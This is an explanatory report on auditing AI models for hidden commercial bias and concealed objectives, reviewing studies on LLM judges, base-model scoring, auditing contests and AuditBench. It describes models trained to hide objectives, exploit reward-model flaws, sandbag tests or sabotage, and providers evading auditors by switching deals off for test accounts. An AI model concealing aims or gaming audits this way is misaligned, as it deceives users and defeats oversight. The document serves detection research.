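Other companies' models are the easiest comparison to find. Models agree so often that one that differs from the rest is easy to notice. In Parikh's study, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Comparing a few answers would reveal such a gap, but not whether Anthropic wanted it. It might be a side effect of training a model to know its own name. Google's models, however, recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

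Other models can also share the bias. If Verbanda's maker has planted flattering reviews across the web, every assistant that reads them may favour the app, and the comparison will show no difference. Developers also use one company's model to judge answers when training another company's model. Parikh found that training on GPT-4o's judgements moved an open model 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, so a paid preference in a widely used judge might spread to models whose developers have no commercial deal.

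Comparing recommendations from before and after a deal avoids some of these problems, because a stable preference for a brand should be the same on both dates. But the provider may also change the model between those dates. Maier and colleagues measured a much lower sponsored rate for GPT-4o than they had inferred from the original study, and they think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name.

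Comparing rates both before and after a deal and across assistants is better than making either comparison alone. Suppose Verbanda's rate rises from 30% to 45% on one assistant after a deal begins and from 28% to 33% on the others. Good reviews or a new version of the app could explain the 5-point rise on the others. The remaining 10 points could come from the deal or from something else that happened only on the first assistant. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 700 answers in each of the four groups. The auditor must also have saved answers from before the deal, since nobody can collect them afterwards.

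A change of sponsor provides a further check. If Verbanda's deal ends and a rival's begins, the assistant should recommend Verbanda less often and the rival more often. One such switch could be a coincidence, but if each product had even odds of gaining on its rivals in the month after its deal began, the probability that ten out of ten would do so by chance is 1 in 1,024. Outsiders rarely know the dates of secret deals, but if a company also buys labelled ads, its first ad gives a rough start date for the commercial relationship.

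An auditor can't tell from a model's answers how the influence was introduced, no matter how many answers they collect. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. A provider can raise the rate at which a model recommends Verbanda from 30% to 45% by adding ln(0.45/0.30) ≈ 0.41 to the score from which the model calculates that word's probability, and ln(0.55/0.70) ≈ −0.24 to the score of every other word. A model trained to recommend Verbanda 45% of the time would give exactly the same answers with no adjustment, so telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the system.

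### Influence through the assistant's questions

An assistant can favour a product through its choice of what to ask the user, before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers who had fixed, hidden preferences. The model GPT-6 Sol asked the shopper one question. A separate recommender then used the question and answer to choose between two products, and had no information about which one had a sponsor.

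In one example, a pair of headphones is more comfortable than its rival and has equal battery life, but it does worse on a third attribute. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares mostly about the third attribute truthfully answers comfort, and the assistant recommends the more comfortable pair. A shopper who cares mostly about comfort has an identical conversation, but the recommendation is right only for that shopper.

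In 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions. The rate was also 40% when the questioner knew that the platform benefited from one product but had instructions to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the questioner had instructions to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. These targeted questions made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

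The 40% in the middle condition is encouraging, but Li's cases all follow one simple template, and no real shoppers took part. The experiment shows that the method can work but doesn't establish whether any company uses it.

The usual matched comparison could completely miss influence that works through the assistant's questions. If an auditor sends a fixed conversation and compares only the final recommendations, a recommender like Li's will pass, because it treats sponsored and unsponsored products alike. In all 20 targeted cases, an LLM judge found that the recommendation was consistent with the conversation but that the assistant's question had not covered the main trade-off. Auditors would therefore need to simulate users with fixed preferences, let the assistant lead the conversation, and compare its questions as well as its recommendations.

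### Hiding the effect from auditors

A provider could also apply a deal to only some users. Camargo describes a hypothetical system that pushes harder on people who seem receptive and more gently on those who seem likely to resist. If a deal raised Verbanda's rate from 30% to 45% for one user in 20 and didn't change it for anyone else, the overall rate would rise by 0.75 percentage points. Detecting that from a random sample of users would take about 59,000 answers on each side, but only about 160 if the auditor knew which users the provider had targeted.

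A provider could exclude suspected auditors even more easily. A research account may be new, have no purchase history and send hundreds of similar questions. If the provider switched the deal off for such accounts, the answers they received would come from P₀ and the distance d would be zero, so collecting more of them would not help. None of these studies reports a provider doing this, but a matched comparison run from test accounts could not rule it out.

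Answers from real users' accounts would be harder to fake. Researchers could ask 1,400 volunteers to send one question each, and to do so again after a suspected deal began. No single account would look like an auditor's, but the wording would have to vary enough to keep the provider from recognising the question. Each volunteer's history would also affect the answer, so the same people should take part both times.

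Several auditors could also pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes this for tests of whether a model treats groups of people fairly. Each participant sends its own queries and shares summary statistics, which divides the work and covers more kinds of questions. But a participant secretly working with the provider could submit invented numbers to make the model look fair, so the method aims to keep the honest participants' estimates reliable even if others lie. Advertisers could join an audit of recommendations and submit false results in the same way, either to hide their own deals or to make it look as if a rival has one.

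## Searching for a concealed objective that nobody has described

An auditor who compares how often an assistant recommends Verbanda already suspects a bias toward Verbanda. Without that suspicion, the auditor has to guess which questions bring out the bias, who benefits from it and which users receive it. For one kind of question, detecting a rise in the recommendation rate from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400 answers on each side of the comparison. Covering 1,000 kinds of question would take 1.4 million on each side, and correcting for so many tests would require more. The search could still miss a bias that appears only when the user mentions Portugal.

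It would be much cheaper if a language model could read ordinary answers and flag anything manipulative, whatever its purpose.

### Judges that don't know what to look for

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can detect a concealed objective that nobody has described. It divided "hidden intentions", its term for covert agendas in a model's outputs, into ten categories. One is commercial manipulation, such as a cooking assistant that mentions a particular brand of appliance without disclosing the sponsor. The others are evasive vagueness, false claims of authority, excessive refusals, invented consensus, insecure code, political slant, flattery of the user's existing beliefs, emotional pressure and disinformation.

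To get answers with known labels, the researchers had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, behave manipulatively on certain topics and normally otherwise. In the commercial category, the models always promoted Mercedes in answers about cars and Lenovo in answers about laptops. The researchers made the manipulation overt to give detectors the best possible chance. Each category has 400 questions, and half of the answers are manipulative. Three people read 40 answers from each category, and their majority verdict matched the label on 95% of the commercial ones.

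Classifiers trained to recognise a behaviour on one topic, such as cars, did badly at recognising it on another, such as laptops, with F1 scores below 0.15 in several categories. They also flagged many harmless answers that merely shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

LLM judges need no training examples, so they can't become tied to one topic in this way. Each judge assessed every answer twice, once with a description of the specific manipulation and once with only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The table shows averages over the ten categories for four of the eleven judges.

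| Judge | F1 score, aim named | F1 score, aim not named | Manipulative answers missed, aim not named | Clean answers flagged, aim not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 2% | 66% |

Every judge's average F1 score fell when the prompt did not name the aim, but the judges made different kinds of errors. o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the clean ones. GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than the older GPT-4.1, since it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulative answers. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage either. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one such model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained away manipulative answers as harmless.

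When GPT-4.1 received all ten definitions at once, its F1 score was 0.83, higher than with no definition but lower than with only the right one. It also flagged 88% of the clean answers in the political category.

Even the better scores would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. With the aim named, GPT-4.1 found 88% of the manipulative answers on average and flagged 10% of the clean ones. If 1% of answers were manipulative, the precision formula gives

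(0.88 × 0.01) / (0.88 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false. Without a named aim, precision would be about 4%.

### Advertising runs against the average

In the commercial category, all eleven judges flagged more of the promotional answers, but also more of the clean ones, when the prompt did not mention commercial manipulation.

| Judge | Promotions found, aim named | Promotions found, aim not named | Clean answers flagged, aim named | Clean answers flagged, aim not named |
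|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 96.5% | 13% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 86.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| o3 | 36% | 56% | 8.5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.5% | 100% | 14.5% | 83% |

GPT-4.1's F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.84 when the aim was left out, possibly because the category's definition stresses covert interests and missing disclosure. A judge looking for those might accept open praise of a Mercedes as an opinion, while a judge with a general instruction might flag any one-sided answer.

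GPT-4.1's higher F1 score would not make it more useful on real traffic. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be about 5% if it were told the hidden aim and 3% if it were not. None of the four judges in the table would reach 6% in either case.

A correct flag in this test also means only that the answer promotes something. In a separate case study, Srivastav and colleagues questioned publicly available models and found examples of all ten categories. In their commercial example, a very small DeepSeek model had to choose between Chevrolet and Dongfeng cars and wrote of "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The researchers count this as commercial manipulation because it disparages one brand and favours the other. But there is no sign that anybody paid for it, and a model that small may have garbled its answer.

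### How far the test resembles an audit

Some of the false alarms may come from how the dataset is labeled. An answer labeled free of advertising could still contain an invented consensus, and a judge that flagged it for that reason would be counted as wrong. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it can't explain the misses. A judge that passes an answer written to promote Mercedes is wrong regardless of how many other categories exist.

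The artificial data are a more serious limitation. Srivastav and colleagues argue that real manipulation is subtler and can develop over a long conversation, so detection in practice must be harder than in their test. This argument is convincing for a judge that reads one answer at a time, but an auditor who asked this assistant for ten car recommendations and got Mercedes ten times would have little need for a judge. The clean answers are also artificial, so false alarm rates could be higher or lower on a commercial assistant's more polished prose.

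Stronger models have since replaced all eleven judges. They may well recognise promotional language more reliably, though the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 gives little reason to expect this.

### Evidence spread over thirty answers

A judge can miss traces that an instruction leaves in text. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) looks for these traces with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not trained further as an assistant.

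Amram instructed a small assistant, Olmo 3 7B, to answer everyday moral questions while secretly wanting to harm the user. The instruction added that these conversations offered no opportunity for harm, so the assistant should behave helpfully. Filters then removed any answer that looked suspicious. For each remaining answer, Amram calculated how probable the base model found it after two different descriptions of the assistant:

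evidence = log P(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

A positive number means that the answer fits the harmful description better. The evidence from one answer is usually weak. In a related comparison between a secretly harmful and a secretly friendly assistant, one answer about a lazy member of a group project scored 0.7, which makes it about twice as probable under the harmful description (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0). But the numbers add up, so 30 answers averaging 0.2 each would total 6, a ratio of about 400 to 1. Amram found that such totals overstate the evidence, so an auditor would have to calibrate them before drawing conclusions.

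In the main test, a set of 30 answers from the secretly harmful assistant scored higher than a set from the ordinary one about 94% of the time. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the rate was 48%, about the same as guessing. An outsider could use the scoring method because it requires only the assistant's answers and a base model. The rate was still 82% when Amram replaced Olmo's base model with one from a different family, Qwen.

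However, the auditor needs a list of candidate aims. Given 30 answers and six possible instructions, the base model identified the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Amram concludes that a vague description, that the assistant "has a hidden intention", mostly detects that the assistant has received some instruction. This description seemed to work as well as the specific one for the harmful assistant, but it also picked out an assistant instructed to love owls and show it, which had no hidden intention. Merely detecting an instruction would be of little use with commercial assistants, whose operators routinely instruct them about tone, format and subject matter.

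An auditor checking for a deal with Verbanda would probably have to write a description that named Verbanda or at least mentioned language apps. Amram didn't test commercial aims, and the aims in the main experiment came from an instruction rather than training.

### Contests with a planted objective

An auditor can also investigate a model by choosing the questions and following up on odd answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in its reward model (the program that rates answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it.

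Three of the four teams in the contest found the concealed objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward model had 52 hidden biases and that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. In their summary of the contest in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) write that tools for decoding a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

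Auditors did worse in another contest, in which some models deliberately underperformed on particular tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditing team correctly classified one model out of five.

Human contests are hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that uses an AI investigator. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each copy, in one of two ways, not to reveal the behaviour under questioning. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

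None of the 14 behaviours involves a sponsor. The closest are a subtle tendency to self-promotion and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It repeated this 16 times for each model and each tool.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
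|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its instructions | 35.5% |
| Also alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Also write the openings of many answers for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Also have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside any chat | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, another language model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without that help, these tools worked no better than chatting, largely because the investigator used them too little or used them badly.

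Having the model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal a trigger that the auditor would not have guessed. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everybody else normally. The investigator rarely found this through chat alone. When asked to write user messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. If an assistant favoured Verbanda only in conversations about Portugal, this technique might produce user messages about Portugal.

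Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools "black-box" because they don't reveal the model's internal activity. But the tools require control over how the software formats a conversation, which the makers of hosted assistants generally don't give users. Someone who can only chat with the assistant is closer to the first row, and a consumer app may not even let them set the instructions.

### How much the benchmark scores mean

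Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents, the easiest group, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations, the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like an assistant that a provider has trained to favour a sponsor.

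The scores are generous because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right. They may also be too harsh, because if some of the Llama models show their planted behaviour only weakly, the investigator may have failed partly for lack of much to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen 3 14B, showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.

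All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included clean models when testing Anthropic's own auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sample is small, and the sabotaging models were not trained to hide what they did.

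### What access to the weights adds

In AuditBench, access to the model's internal activity gave the investigator limited help. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into more interpretable features. In one group of models, it raised the investigator's success at finding a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the tools without internal access achieved 15 in 16. On models with the stronger training against disclosure, the tools that used internal activity did worse on average than plain chat.

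Later work has improved these tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a better way to push a model's internal activity towards honesty. This raised discovery rates on the document-trained models from about 43% to between 83% and 91%. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 83% to 87% on those models by having them continue raw text. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers trained a small add-on that makes a model report what it has learned. With the add-on, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time across the whole benchmark, barely more than the 58.0% achieved with raw text.

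Access to the weights may still matter despite these results. Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator, often failed to make sense of the tools' output. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming problems, yet the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. Anyone who holds the weights can also use techniques that a hosted assistant blocks, such as having the model continue raw text.

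### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before the suspect training can look for what changed without knowing the hidden objective. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested this in *Localize-and-Detect*. They trained models to insert particular content into answers for one kind of task, such as the word "Guatemala" into short verses. The auditor knew neither the task nor the content.

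The method measures how much the trained model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's on each of 141 candidate tasks. It selects the three tasks with the largest differences and collects answers from both models. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the trained model's answers and in none of the original's.

The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 models. In many of the others, the planted content rarely appeared. The method succeeded in 45 of the 53 cases where that content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It flagged only one of 30 clean models. Access to internal activity did not make it better at finding the task.

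The search for repeated phrases needed the original model's answers for comparison. When Sun and colleagues ran it without them but supplied the right task, it flagged 107 of the 108 models with concealed objectives and also 28 of the 30 clean ones, because ordinary answers to the same kind of request share many phrases.

This method could miss a paid recommendation even when the original model is available. In one case, the planted word "Birds" appeared in 92% of the trained model's verses, but the method missed it because the original model also wrote about birds. If an assistant recommended Verbanda in 30% of answers before the deal and 45% after, the name would not count as new, and 45% would be below the 60% threshold. The method is better suited to detecting a brand that the original model never mentioned.

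Kocher and colleagues run the two models on random web text, rather than on chosen questions, and compare the scores they give to every possible next token. They then list the tokens whose scores training raised most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, the list contained words related to more than a third of the biases, although nobody had searched for any of them. Because the method measures scores rather than finished answers, it could in principle detect a brand that training had made more likely, even if the original model already mentioned it.

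Both methods need the output probabilities of the original model and the modified one, and Kocher and colleagues' method needs the raw scores. Outsiders could obtain the original when a shop builds its assistant on an open-weight model such as Llama. Sun and colleagues' method could then narrow down the tasks if the shop's service also revealed the five most probable tokens at each step. For an assistant such as ChatGPT, outsiders have no earlier version without the deal to compare it with.

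### What training data can reveal

Knowing who benefits from a hidden objective makes it easier to find, but may not be enough. Lamerton and Roger found that auditors questioning a model from outside mostly missed a loyalty with a narrow trigger. Auditors who knew whom the loyalty benefited did better, but still seldom found it. Outsiders looking for hidden advertising can at least start with the companies that buy labelled ads.

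Lamerton and Roger had a much better chance of finding a concealed objective when they could search the training data. A language model that read samples of the data picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the total, although it made more mistakes as that share fell. A regulator with the power to demand training data could run a similar search for conversations that favour a sponsor.

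Such a search would fail if the data contained no visible sign of the preference. Amram describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which an assistant told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though anyone inspecting the data would have seen only digits. The effect is unreliable, and Amram could not reproduce the preference for owls in Olmo.

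Parikh found that a model can also come to prefer a brand that its training data rarely recommend. An inspector could therefore read thousands of training examples without finding one that favours the brand.
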